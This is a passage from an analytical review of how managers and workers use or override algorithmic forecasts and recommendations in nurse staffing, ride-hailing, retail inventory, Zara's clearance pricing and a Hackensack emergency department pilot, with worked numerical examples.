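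Nine participants wanted explanations for the forecasts as well as for the suggestions. One asked why the tool predicted more absences for 16 March. The prototype gave no reasons for its forecasts, so managers couldn't tell whether a forecast already reflected what they knew.

### Explanations in a working hospital

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital in Taiwan that used explanations with real schedules. It compares six months of manual scheduling in 2023 with the following six months, when software scheduled 156 nurses in eight departments. The software's machine-learning model predicts how much work each nurse can take on, rather than patient demand, using 18 inputs such as fatigue, experience and recent overtime. Another program then builds a monthly schedule that meets the minimum staffing for each shift.

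The software explained its predictions with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. For example, a nurse's capacity score of 60 might be the average score of 70, minus 8 for overtime, minus 5 for night shifts, plus 3 for experience. The schedule also depends on staffing minimums, rest rules and colleagues' requests, so a nurse who understands the score may still not know why they had to work on Saturday night.

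The time needed to prepare a schedule fell from 32 hours a month to 6, and the error rate fell from 18.3% to 4.8%. Nurses' satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. New nurses made up 27% of the staff, and their share of night shifts fell from 42% under manual scheduling to 27% under the new system. No group used the software without explanations, so these gains may have come entirely from automating the schedule. Other changes at the hospital during the year could also have contributed.

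Just over half the nurses, 82 of 156, looked at the explanations regularly. Those who looked more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.456, or about 21% of the variation in satisfaction), but satisfied nurses may have been more interested in the system. In a survey, 122 nurses said the explanations helped them understand their shifts, so at least 40 of them did not look at the explanations regularly. Shia and colleagues did not test whether the nurses understood the explanations correctly.

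Managers also used the explanations to show staff the reasons for their assignments. One said that staff complained less about unfair schedules as a result. Explaining a finished schedule may prevent a good deal of conflict on a ward, but it does not necessarily help a manager find mistakes. If the overtime records were out of date, for instance, the software could give a clear explanation for an unfair assignment.

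### What nurses expect software to miss

Nurses who have never used an AI scheduling system expect both benefits and problems. Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems*, held four focus groups with 21 nurses, supervisors and temporary staff in Switzerland. Thirteen participants (62%) thought AI could make scheduling more efficient and fair, while eight (38%) worried about its reliability and the loss of human oversight. The percentages are imprecise because a participant who stayed silent when a colleague raised a worry may have shared it.

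Participants feared that hospitals would rely too heavily on the software and struggle when it failed or used old data. *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* (Gerlach, Renggli and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the same discussions. Participants doubted that software would detect how physically or emotionally exhausted a colleague was. The system in Taiwan calculates fatigue from things like consecutive shifts and overtime, so it wouldn't account for a nurse having been awake all night with a sick child.

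This is private information about the supply of staff, like the missing certificates at Dublin Airport. A forecast that a shift needs seven nurses can be correct even when the manager is right that the seven on the roster can't do the work. Participants wanted the software to produce a basic schedule that people could correct, and a person to have the final say. They also hoped a neutral system would reduce arguments about favouritism, but those arguments could return if managers made too many corrections without explaining them.

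Renggli and colleagues also built a small scheduling model that illustrates why staffing numbers need explanations. A training unit needed at least eight people each morning and three each evening, or 77 shifts a week. But the model had to give each of the unit's 33 schedulable employees at least four shifts, or 132 in total, so it put as many as 20 people on some shifts. A manager who saw only the 20 might expect a surge of patients, when the cause was the four-shift minimum.

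### Forecasting births from due dates

*Development and Implementation of a Birth Forecasting Tool to Optimize Resources* (Joosse, Jongsma and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that maternity services around Utrecht, in the Netherlands, used during the COVID-19 pandemic. Almost all pregnant women in the Netherlands have a blood test at about 11 weeks, and the order form includes the due date. A regional laboratory therefore had information about future births that hospitals and midwives could not easily get from their own systems.

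The method is simpler than machine learning. Few babies arrive exactly when expected, so the tool spreads the births due in each week over the surrounding weeks, according to how long pregnancies last nationally. If *n*<sub>v</sub> is the number of births due in week *v*, and *p*<sub>k</sub> the share of babies born *k* weeks after the week they are due, the expected number of births in week *w* is

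*B*<sub>w</sub> = Σ<sub>v</sub> *n*<sub>v</sub> *p*<sub>w−v</sub>.

Suppose 100 births are due in the first week, 160 in the second and 100 in the third. If half of all babies arrive in the week they are due, a quarter a week early and a quarter a week late, the expected number in the second week is 25 + 80 + 25 = 130. The peak remains, but is lower than the due dates suggest. Joosse and colleagues used the real national distribution and simulated each week 1,000 times to get a range as well as an average.

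In 14 municipalities from 2015 to 2017, the correlation between forecast and actual births was 0.45 for single weeks, 0.61 for two-week periods and 0.67 for three-week periods. Squaring these figures shows that the forecasts accounted for about 20%, 37% and 45% of the variation in births. Hospital managers and maternity staff chose the two-week version as a compromise between accuracy and detail.

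The laboratory had records for only some of the pregnancies, so the researchers rescaled the actual births before comparing them with the forecast. The test therefore measures how well the tool predicted rises and falls, but provides little evidence of whether it predicted the right total. Every actual number fell within the 95% range. Accurate 95% ranges should miss about four of the roughly 78 two-week periods in three years, so these ranges were probably too wide.

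### Too vague for a shift but useful for a season

From July 2021, the team sent the region's maternity network forecasts extending 13 weeks ahead. Six months later, three hospital workers and one community midwife from the network met to discuss the tool. They had not used it for daily staffing. Most women give birth within a period of about five weeks around the due date, and a ward can't work out from a two-week total how many midwives it needs on a given night. The forecast also didn't predict which hospital each woman would go to.

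The same forecast could still be useful over a longer period, as a rough calculation shows. The 14 municipalities averaged 8,849 births a year, or about 24 a day. If births occur independently, the daily number typically varies by about √24, or 5. An increase of 15% adds fewer than four births a day, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Over 13 weeks, however, it adds about 330 births to the usual 2,210, while the typical chance variation is only about 47. If the forecast is right, a planner can be fairly sure that the season will be busy, but can't use it to decide how many staff a particular night needs.

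In the summer and autumn of 2021, births were about 10% to 20% above the seasonal average. Maternity services responded by holding more regional meetings about the pressure on capacity, and held fewer when demand fell in December. They cancelled training, working groups and social events so staff would be available for patients. The forecast also helped them decide when to schedule holidays and courses.

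Participants said the forecast helped them convey the urgency of the situation to senior management. A chart of expected births gives managers a specific claim to check, so it is harder to dismiss than a complaint about being very busy. Joosse and colleagues do not report whether management provided more staff or money as a result. The responses they describe mostly freed up existing staff, and cancelling training causes problems later.

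The forecast also gave hospitals and midwives a shared view of demand. Before, each organisation had planned from its own figures, and participants described competition and a reluctance to share information. The organisations cooperated more after the forecast was introduced. Participants also thought the figures could help them explain to parents why a preferred hospital might be full. One participant put parents' chance of having the birth in their chosen hospital at about 60%.

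This is encouraging but weak evidence. One of the four people at the meeting described the group as "believers" in this way of working, and colleagues who ignored the forecasts may have had a different view. The pandemic was also forcing hospitals to cooperate for reasons unrelated to the forecasts. The researchers did not compare staffing, waiting times or transfers between hospitals before and after the tool arrived.

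Managers could also use a forecast to argue for fewer staff. One participant in Rollwagen and colleagues' study worried that a personnel department might use optimised schedules to justify cutting jobs, but assumed this wouldn't happen. An average is especially easy to misuse this way. A region that averages 24 births a day will have more than 24 on nearly half of all days, so a service staffed only for the average would often be short of staff.

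## Field experiments on following and overriding algorithms

The hospital studies relied on fictional schedules, interviews or comparisons of one period with another. Researchers have also worked with companies whose staff or drivers receive recommendations from algorithms in their normal work, so real money depended on whether people followed them. Most of the decisions studied concerned goods or prices. The closest to staffing is a ride-hailing driver's choice of where to look for the next passenger.

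### Drivers told where to go

Ride-hailing software may recommend that an idle driver move to another district, because the platform can serve more passengers if drivers are already nearby. In *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied the introduction of such recommendations on a large Asian platform, using detailed records of drivers' work and driver surveys. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it contradicted their own experience of that place at that time, or when other drivers were doing something different.

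One person's experience can be a poor guide even when remembered correctly. Suppose half of all drivers who wait near a stadium on Friday evenings find a passenger within ten minutes. A driver who has tried it five times and succeeded once will doubt a recommendation to go there. But by chance alone, about 19% of drivers with five attempts would have a record that bad or worse. A driver who then stays away never gets the further experience that would correct the impression.

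Experience can also give a driver information that the platform lacks. The driver may have failed at the stadium because the police close the nearest road after matches, which the platform's map doesn't show. Records of which advice drivers followed don't show whether the driver failed for this reason or was just unlucky.

Copying other drivers has the same ambiguity. If seven drivers suddenly leave a railway station, they may all have heard that the trains have stopped, or six may be following the first. Liu and colleagues call this copying "herding" and found that it was weaker among more experienced drivers and after the algorithm's advice had turned out well. Experience and good results from past advice were also associated with greater use of the algorithm.

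Drivers may also have a financial reason to refuse, because the platform designed the recommendations to improve the whole system. Suppose 100 drivers are waiting at an airport for 60 passengers whose fares average €30, while 20 people in a suburb want €10 rides and have no driver nearby. If 20 drivers move, the platform serves 80 passengers instead of 60. But each driver who moves earns €10, compared with an average of €18 if everyone had stayed, while those who stay average €22.50.

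A terminal manager could face a similar conflict. Lending a crew to another terminal may shorten queues across the airport but lengthen the manager's own queue, and the manager may be judged only on their own. A better explanation of the forecast would not remove this reason to refuse. To remove it, the airport would have to judge managers on queues across all terminals.

Surveys of drivers support the idea that the personal benefit matters. *i-Rebalance* (2024) asked 99 drivers for Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, to consider recommendations in various working situations. It reports that drivers were more likely to accept a district they already liked or one with a higher expected income, and that more obedient drivers accepted more often. *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers* (2022) surveyed 576 US drivers. Less experienced drivers were more likely to follow a platform's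 suggestions, as were highly satisfied drivers and those who had completed more trips during the shift. Long distances put drivers off, and temporarily higher fares attracted them.

The US survey seems to contradict Liu and colleagues on experience. Experienced drivers may copy others less, which makes them more open to the algorithm, but they also have more memories that can conflict with its advice. The drivers in the surveys were also predicting their own behavior, and someone who accepts a 20-minute unpaid drive on a questionnaire might refuse it at the end of a long shift.

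Each driver in these studies decides only where to go themselves, and bears the cost. A duty manager moves other people, gets the same pay whatever the decision, and usually has the authority to insist. Managers also get better evidence about advice they reject. A manager who ignores a forecast of 750 passengers can still count how many arrive, whereas a driver who ignores a recommendation doesn't see what would have happened in the other district.

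### Changing the order or changing the forecast

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a software tool's decisions. Their overrides significantly reduced profitability on average. However, merchants did better than the tool on products in the growth stage of their life cycle, and worse on mature and declining ones.

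Kesavan and colleagues (2025) ran a large experiment at a US chain of car-parts shops, where people adjusted the forecast inputs to an inventory algorithm. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, this raised profits by 4.92% on average. The adjustments helped most with products that had high margins, little sales history or large suppliers.

The results of the two experiments agree more than their averages suggest. Products in the growth stage usually have a shorter sales history than mature ones, so in both experiments people seem to have helped where the software had less data. A merchant may know that a new car model is becoming popular before many of its parts have worn out. With a brake pad that has sold steadily for ten years, the merchant is more likely to react to random variation that the software has correctly ignored.

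Changing an input also leaves the rest of the calculation to the software. Suppose weekly demand for a part follows a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and a missing part costs three times as much as a leftover one. The newsvendor rule gives a stock of about 47. A merchant who learns that a new garage will need another 20 a week can raise the forecast to 60, and the software will raise the stock to 67. A merchant who overrides the stock level has to work out the safety margin too. One who forgets the margin and stocks 60 can expect shortages and leftovers to cost about a quarter more than with 67.

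This could explain some of the difference between the experiments, but the products, people and software quality may also have differed. A retailer could test this by randomly assigning some merchants to change forecasts and others to change orders. A merchant who changes an input could still count the new garage twice.

The 2025 experiment also showed that forecast accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether human judgement saves money. Suppose people adjust the forecasts for 100 parts, making 90 of them worse by one unit each and 10 of them better by five units each. Total error rises by 40 units. If each unit of error costs €1 for the 90 cheap parts and €20 for the 10 expensive ones, the adjustments add €90 in costs but save €1,000. A company that measured only accuracy would stop people from making these adjustments, even though they save €910 overall.

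An airport could likewise allow more discretion in the first wave of departures, when a staff shortage may make many people miss flights, than on a quiet afternoon. It could also invite more adjustments to forecasts for a new route than for an ordinary Tuesday. The 4.92% figure doesn't carry over to airports, because idle staff hours, unlike a shop's leftover parts, can't be kept for later.

### When people follow the algorithm they can't inspect

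DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment at a large multinational fashion company whose employees allocate stock to shops. They compared employees' use of an interpretable algorithm, whose workings employees could see, with their use of an uninterpretable one, then studied in the field why their use differed.

MIT Sloan reports that employees were more likely to accept the recommendations they could not inspect. One proposed reason is that people who can see an algorithm's workings may overestimate how well they understand them, and so feel qualified to correct the result. For example, an employee might see that a recommendation of 30 coats is based on recent sales, remember that warm weather reduced those sales for a week, and raise the number to 40 without knowing whether the algorithm had already allowed for the weather. An employee who sees only the number 30 would find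 it harder to identify something to correct.

The other proposed reason is that colleagues had helped develop the uninterpretable algorithm. Employees can judge the people who helped create a calculation even if they can't judge the calculation itself. Similarly, employees at Dublin Airport who had a personal stake in the forecasting grew more confident in it. But involving respected colleagues would also make people more willing to accept a bad forecast, unless those colleagues had tested it properly.

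The experiment compared two algorithms, so the explanation may not have caused the whole difference in acceptance. If the opaque algorithm's recommendations looked more sensible, employees would have had another reason to follow it. A better test would show everyone the same recommendations but explain them to only half the participants. Feddersen did this with sales forecasts and found that transparency led participants to make smaller changes to the forecasts. But those participants knew only the sales history, whereas the fashion company's employees probably had their own theories about what sells.

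Accepting more recommendations helps only when they are better than what the person would have chosen. In Wang and colleagues' field experiment on loans, described in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, people and an algorithm together did better than either alone. This held in all four conditions, which varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The evaluators added most when they noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm and used them to override bad recommendations.

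A shortage of coats in a shop is also easier to correct than a shortage of nurses on a ward, because the company may be able to send more coats next week. An allocator can therefore risk following an unexplained number to see what happens, while a ward manager has more need to spot a bad number before acting on it. Feature transparency might be a reasonable compromise in staffing, because it gives the manager few details to tinker with.

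### How predictable demand is, and how far ahead

*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) examines when people should take part in forecasting at all. The study covered demand forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational consumer-goods company supplies to one of China's largest online retailers. The forecasting system combined machine learning with information from the retailer.

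The researchers compared three levels of human involvement. Under automation, people design and train the system, but it makes the forecasts. Under adjustable automation, people intervene only at the main steps of forecasting. Under augmentation, they take part in every step. To make the comparison fair, the researchers matched products by turnover, price, segment and category. Matching can't remove unrecorded differences, such as a planner giving more attention to a product that is about to change.

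Augmentation worked best for long-range forecasts with low uncertainty. Human input was least likely to help with near-term forecasts with high uncertainty. This may seem surprising, since uncertain situations sound like the ones that need human judgement.

Judgement can do more harm when demand is erratic. Suppose weekly sales vary randomly around 100, with a standard deviation of 30 and no connection between one week and the next. A forecast of 100 has a typical error of 30. Replacing it with last week's sales raises the typical error to 30 × √2, or about 42, because both weeks vary. If the standard deviation is only 3, the same replacement raises the error from 3 to about 4, and a planner who knows about a promotion two months away could easily make up for that increase.

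The car-parts experiment seems to conflict with this, because judgement helped with products that had little sales history, and sales of such products are uncertain. But uncertainty can have different causes. Sales of a new part may be uncertain because the software has little data, and a person can sometimes fill the gap. Sales that vary for no discoverable reason are as hard for a person to predict as for the software. The studies also differ in that Revilla and colleagues measured accuracy, while the car-parts experiment measured profit.

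For staffing, this suggests asking for human input mainly on the monthly roster, since a planner may know about a concert or a new airline that is not reflected in the forecast. For the next quarter-hour, the software may already have the latest counts, and a supervisor who responds to each small surge may be reacting to random variation. But the finding is an average for consumer goods, and news of a diverted flight would still justify overriding a forecast for the next hour.

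### Showing Zara's managers what the software was maximising

The fashion retailer Zara found that a successful trial didn't make managers follow its pricing software. In 2008 it tested a system that recommends prices for clearance sales, and clearance revenue rose by 5.8%. Managers' pay depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to adopt the recommendations willingly. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analyses about 374,000 pricing decisions the managers made during seven sales from 2010 to 2013, in up to 84 countries.

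| Winter 2010 sale | Countries with Zara-owned stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 34 | 22 |
| Recommended price followed | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Lower price chosen | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Higher price chosen | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut a price that the software recommended leaving alone. Before the software arrived, they had estimated when each group of products would sell out:

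sell-out week = current week + remaining stock / weekly sales.

If that date fell after the end of the sale, they usually lowered the price. Suppose 600 shirts remain, 50 sell each week at €20, and the sale has eight weeks left. The shirts would take 12 weeks to sell, so under the old rule managers would cut the price. If a price of €10 raises sales to 75 a week, all 600 will sell, for €6,000. Leaving the price at €20 sells only 400 but brings in €8,000. The software was designed to choose the price that brought in more revenue, while managers could see the 200 unsold shirts.

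The old rule still influenced managers after they got the software. Each extra week to the predicted sell-out date raised the chance of an override by 0.9 percentage points in countries with Zara-owned stores and by 1.0 point in franchise countries. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers gave too much weight to stock because it was more visible than future revenue. They can't prove this explanation because they didn't control the conditions in which managers set prices.

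Queues could have the same effect on a checkpoint supervisor. If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, the newsvendor rule sets staffing so that a quarter of shifts run short, because preventing more shortages would cost too much. The queues on those shifts are easier to see than the wages saved on the others, so a supervisor may override a sensible recommendation after every long queue.

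A heavier workload had opposite effects in the two groups. Each additional price to set within a product group made managers of Zara-owned stores 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the algorithm, but franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. The franchise managers behaved more like the participants in Snyder and colleagues' joke experiment, who relied more on the algorithm when they were busy. The managers of Zara-owned stores may have fallen back on their old habit of merging prices to have fewer to set. They also worked together at headquarters, where they may have felt they had to prove themselves.

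Zara changed the display twice. In 2011 it began showing managers their clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have fetched at regular prices. A manager might see a score of 55 without knowing whether that was good. In 2012 Zara added the manager's own score for the same product group and week of the previous year, so the manager could compare the 55 with, for example, a 52.

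To estimate the effect on franchise managers, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca subtracted the change in adherence among managers of Zara-owned stores:

effect = (franchise after − franchise before) − (owned after − owned before).

Showing the score alone had no significant effect. Adding last year's score raised franchise managers' adherence to the software by about 9.5 percentage points. The quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least increased their adherence by 15.3 points, while the quarter who had followed it most reduced theirs by 4.7.

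Some of that contrast may be chance. Managers with unusually low or high adherence in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next, even if the display stays the same. This doesn't explain the average increase, but something else that affected franchises in 2012 could have contributed to it, because Zara introduced the display everywhere at once. Managers of Zara-owned stores also saw the new display and had helped to design it. If it influenced them too, subtracting their change would make the estimate too low. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call the results preliminary.

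Revenue scores were higher overall in the winter 2013 sale than in 2010, but that comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes in the business. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who overrode the software more often earned less revenue. Unpopular clothes could also explain this pattern, because they bring in less money at any price and leave unsold stock, which prompts overrides. Managers' average adherence to the software's recommendations remained below 70%.

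Prices are easier to change than staffing, because a Zara manager can mark down shirts without asking anyone to work late or change location. If a new display raised adherence by 9.5 points at an airport, some of the additional recommendations that staff accepted might fail because no crew was available.

### Feedback on past overrides

Zara's display didn't show managers whether their overrides had been wise, because nobody could observe what a shirt would have earned at the price the manager rejected. A score of 55 against the previous year's 52 could reflect better prices, better clothes or a colder winter.

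Staffing software can give more specific feedback if it forecasts arrivals. Suppose it predicts 600 passengers in an hour and recommends four lanes, but the supervisor opens five and 720 passengers come. If each lane screens 150 passengers an hour, five lanes were needed. The software can calculate this because the number of lanes hardly affects the number of arrivals.

Such feedback is more useful if supervisors record the reason for each override. Suppose nine of a supervisor's 20 overrides last month improved on the recommendation, including four of the five that followed news about a flight but only five of the other 15. The supervisor should keep acting on flight news and be more cautious about the rest, whereas the total alone would suggest overriding less in general. Five cases are too few to be sure, so an airport would do better to combine the records of all its supervisors.

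The feedback also has to be easy to take in. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Ben-David and colleagues in which an app warned customers when they were about to overdraw their bank accounts. Many customers did nothing, even though they had no reason to distrust the warning, and simpler messages got more responses. A short message such as "Your overrides for flight news were right four times out of five" may therefore work better than a page of charts.

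J-PAL's *Errors, Efforts, and Earnings* describes a trial involving 9,000 taxi drivers. Some receive personal feedback meant to correct their beliefs, some receive demand forecasts and route advice, some receive both, and some receive neither. The comparison will help show whether people need to correct their own beliefs before they can use a forecast well. For example, if feedback raises earnings only among drivers who also have the forecasts, an airport would have reason to introduce the two together.

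### Recommendations that allow for deviations

Designers can change the software's recommendations to suit what people are likely to do, instead of trying to bring managers closer to the software, as Zara did. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun and colleagues (2022) tried this in a large field experiment in warehouses where workers get packing instructions from software. They predicted when workers would deviate from the instructions and adjusted the algorithm to fit. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list this experiment among several studies in which researchers improved an algorithm after finding out why people deviated from it.

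Suppose the software can recommend a small box into which the items only just fit. Using it instead of a larger one saves 10 cents, but a packer who tries, gives up and fetches the larger box wastes time worth 15 cents. If *p* is the probability of giving up, the small box is the better recommendation when

10(1 − *p*) > 15*p*,

which means when *p* is below 40%. For orders above that, the software should recommend the larger box from the start. The packer then has no reason to deviate, and the warehouse loses a theoretical saving that it was unlikely to get.

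Predicting deviations case by case can be much better than relying on an average. In the earlier example, lending a screening crew could gain €100 or lose €1,000, so it was worthwhile only if adherence was above about 91%. Suppose supervisors follow each step 95% of the time on quiet days and 70% on busy ones, and half of all days are quiet. Average adherence is then 82.5%, so software that used the average would never recommend the loan. If it recommended the loan only on quiet days, the airport would gain about €43 per quiet day on average.

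Packing decisions are about goods rather than staff, and a busy warehouse packs enough orders to show which instructions workers tend to ignore. Terminals lend each other crews much less often, so estimates like 95% and 70% would take a long time to establish. Those estimates could also change as soon as a new manager arrived.

*Vehicle Rebalancing Under Adherence Uncertainty* (2024) presents a model that recommends where all of a platform's available drivers should go at once, allowing for the chance that some will refuse. Many earlier models made one recommendation at a time and updated the next after seeing the driver's response. Planning for all drivers together is useful when there is no time to wait for replies.

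A manager offering overtime has a similar problem. If an airport needs 10 extra officers and each person asked has a 60% chance of accepting, asking 10 people will bring in six on average. Asking 17 will bring in an average of 10.2, but if they decide independently, the airport still has a 36% chance of getting fewer than 10. Asking 20 reduces that chance to 13% but may bring in two or more officers too many. The choice between 17 and 20 depends on how harmful a shortage would be compared with a surplus.

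Software that adjusts its recommendations for expected refusals can mislead people if it hides the forecast. Suppose an airport needs six lanes, but the software recommends seven because a certain supervisor usually opens one fewer than it recommends. A replacement who follows the recommendation will open an unnecessary lane. The regular supervisor may also notice that the recommendations are always too high and start subtracting two. Showing the expected number of passengers separately would let both supervisors check the recommendation against a figure that doesn't depend on their habits.

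## Operating records from hospitals and shops

Staffing records rarely show why staffing differed from the software's recommendation. If the software recommends seven lanes and only six open, the supervisor may have disagreed or may not have had a crew for the seventh. At an emergency department in New Jersey, however, nursing leaders reported for ten weeks in 2022 whether they had followed each day's recommendation and, if not, why.

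*Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the emergency department at Hackensack University Medical Center tried out software that forecast patient arrivals and recommended how many nurses to have on duty. The department handles about 90,000 adult visits a year.

### Six weeks ahead and the day before

The department schedules its regular nurses, whom Hu and colleagues call base nurses, weeks in advance. Closer to the day, it can add "surge nurses" by offering incentive pay, well above the normal rate, for extra shifts. Hu and colleagues built a separate forecast for each decision. The early forecast used coarse information such as the weekday and time of day. The forecast made the day before could add newer information, such as recent arrivals, the number of patients already in the department and the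 weather.

Both models were linear regressions, which add or subtract an amount for each input. In an invented example, the early model starts from 90 arrivals and adds 12 because the day is a Monday, giving 102. On the Sunday before, the later model adds 6 because the department is unusually full and subtracts 3 because heavy rain is due, giving 105.

The newer information reduced the average error only a little, from 13.4% of arrivals to 12.1%. Hu and colleagues also tried a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, but neither predicted better than the day-ahead regression.

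The early forecast produced a weekly template. For Mondays it called for 20 nurses from 7 am to 7 pm, 12 from 11 am to 11 pm and 17 overnight, so 32 nurses would be on duty in the afternoon. The day-ahead forecast could add to this number but not reduce it:

extra nurses = max(0, *N*<sub>update</sub> − *N*<sub>plan</sub>),

where *N*<sub>plan</sub> is the number already planned and *N*<sub>update</sub> the number that the new forecast requires. If the update called for 34 nurses on Monday afternoon, the software recommended two more. If it called for 30, the recommendation stayed at 32. An update that is equally likely to come out two above or two below the plan therefore raises the recommendation by one nurse on average.

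Nursing leaders received an email before noon with the next day's expected arrivals, the recommended staffing and links for reporting what they did. Hu and colleagues do not mention the email giving reasons for the forecast or a range of uncertainty, so the forecast was unexplained, although the model behind it was simple. Because the model predicted arrivals, calling in extra nurses would not make its forecast look wrong, whereas a forecast of long waits can look wrong when extra nurses shorten them.

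### Lower costs and longer waits

Hu and colleagues compared 57 days of the old practice, from 2 May to 27 June 2022, with 69 days of the new one, from 28 June to 4 September.

| Average or total | Old practice | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients a day | 244.8 | 249.0 |
| Base nurses on duty | 11.10 | 11.09 |
| Surge nurses on duty | 10.01 | 7.51 |
| Wait to be evaluated (hours) | 0.49 | 0.55 |
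| Treatment time (hours) | 4.75 | 4.93 |
| Total stay (hours) | 9.55 | 9.14 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Nurses in the department | 60 | 53 |
| Nurses with over five years' experience | 18 | 13 |
| Nursing hours worked by travel nurses | 27% | 19% |

After adjusting for differences in patient numbers, crowding and waiting times, Hu and colleagues estimated that the department spent $162.04 less per hour on nurses when it used the software. That would save about $1.4 million over a year.

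They conclude that the saving did not harm the flow of patients. Most of their measures did not change significantly, but the average wait rose by about three and a half minutes (p = 0.019). With 249 patients a day, that is about 15 hours of extra waiting for a saving of about $3,900, or roughly $260 per hour. A hospital might reasonably accept that, but it should count the extra waiting as a harm.

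About 14 patients gave up and left in the first period and about 19 in the second. These numbers are too small to show anything but a very large change, so they are less reassuring than they look.

### Unable to comply

While using the software, the department averaged 3.5 fewer nurses on duty than recommended. For the 7 am to 7 pm shift, leaders reported following the recommendation on 12 of the 69 days (17.4%) and being unable to find enough nurses on 28 days (40.6%).

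An adherence rate of 17.4% could reflect distrust of the forecast, a shortage of available staff, or both, because a recommendation takes effect only if the leader is willing to follow it and can find the staff. If these are independent, adherence is the product of the two probabilities. It is 27% whether leaders accept 90% of recommendations and can fill 30% of them, or accept 30% and can fill 90%. A better explanation of the forecast might change the behaviour of leaders who reject most recommendations, but it would do almost nothing for those who can't find nurses.

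The template shows how hard it was to comply at Hackensack. It required 303 twelve-hour shifts a week. If each of the department's 53 nurses worked three shifts a week, a common full-time pattern in the United States, they would cover 159. Incentive shifts and travel nurses, who work on temporary contracts, would have to cover the other 144. The template averages 21.6 nurses on duty at any time, while the records show only 18.6. If both figures count nurses in the same way, the department had three fewer nurses on duty than it had planned six weeks earlier, even before counting any extra nurses the day-ahead forecast indicated were needed.

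A shortage of available nurses explains only some of the departures from the recommendation. Leaders couldn't find enough nurses on 28 days. On the other 41 days, they reported following the recommendation 12 times, or 29%. They also commonly reported calling in more nurses than recommended because they expected more patients. Those were true overrides, and some may have rested on good information that the forecast lacked. The hospital could check by comparing arrivals on those days with both the forecast and the leaders' expectations.

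The leaders' reports may also understate disagreement with the software. Telling an employer that nobody was available is easier than saying that the software's number seemed too high, and a leader who doubted the number might have stopped phoning sooner.

A hospital could separate these cases by recording four numbers for each shift. Suppose the software recommends 25 nurses, the leader decides on 24, 21 agree to work and 20 turn up. The shift is five nurses below the recommendation, but only the leader's reduction of one has anything to do with trust in the forecast. Three more are missing because too few nurses agreed to work, and one because a nurse was absent.

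Hu and colleagues suggest that the hospital could ease the recruitment problem by paying more for shifts at short notice, since it offered the same incentive pay however late it called. It could also use agency nurses, though at some risk to the quality of care. Making the final forecast later would improve its accuracy but leave less time to find anyone.

### Where the saving came from

The department averaged 21.1 nurses on duty under the old practice and 18.6 with the software, a drop of 2.5. Dividing the saving of $162 an hour by 2.5 gives about $65, a plausible hourly cost for a nurse. The department may therefore have saved money simply because fewer nurses were working.

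The software had not recommended that reduction. Actual staffing averaged 18.6 nurses, 3.5 below the recommendation, so the recommendation averaged about 22.1, one more than the department had under the old practice. At $65 an hour per nurse, following it in full would have cost about $65 an hour more than before. On these figures, the department saved money only because it staffed below the recommendation.

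Travel nurses account for most of the drop. As the average number of nurses on duty fell from 21.1 to 18.6, travel nurses' share of the hours fell from 27% to 19%. Their average number on duty therefore fell from about 5.7 to 3.5, while the number of other nurses on duty fell by only about 0.3. The total number of nurses in the department and the number on duty both fell by 12%. Contracts that ended in early summer could have produced this pattern without any forecast.

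Hu and colleagues had no similar emergency department for comparison, so anything else that changed at the end of June could have affected the results. Their cost calculation adjusts for weekday, time of day, arrivals and crowding, but not for the number of nurses available or their experience. The changed workforce could bias the comparison either way. Replacing expensive travel nurses would make the software appear to save more money than it did, and losing five of the 18 most experienced nurses could make its effect on waits look worse.

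Adjusting for waiting times creates another problem, because staffing affects how long people wait. If patients wait 30 minutes both on a day with 21 nurses and on a day with 18, the day with 21 was probably harder, perhaps because the patients were sicker. Comparing the costs of the two days as if they were equally demanding exaggerates the saving.

A fairer argument for the software is that it helped leaders assign scarce surge nurses to the busiest shifts. Hu and colleagues compared the number of patients in the department each hour with the number its nurses could look after, at four patients per nurse. They counted each patient waiting for a bed elsewhere in the hospital as a third of a patient. The average squared difference between the two numbers fell by 34%, which they interpret as a closer match between staffing and workload.

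But this measure can also improve when a department with spare capacity loses nurses. Suppose the workload is always equivalent to 70 patients. With 21 nurses, the department can look after 84 patients, and the squared difference is 14² = 196. With 19 nurses, it can look after 76, and the squared difference falls to 6² = 36, even though the scheduling is no better.

A hospital could test the day-ahead forecast by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether leaders receive the email. Days with and without the email would then have, on average, the same template, staff and season. Testing the template would take longer, because the hospital has to set it weeks ahead. Hu and colleagues recommend studies at several hospitals.

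### The objection about labour cost

Park and Newbold (2026), in *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, an editorial on nurse staffing, argue that some of the most capable staffing tools are already oriented towards labour cost. Their example is the Hackensack pilot, a study they call careful and transparent. Its main result was that nursing costs fell without measurable harm to patient flow. They worry about harm that the recorded measures miss, such as when a patient's condition worsens before any indicator changes.

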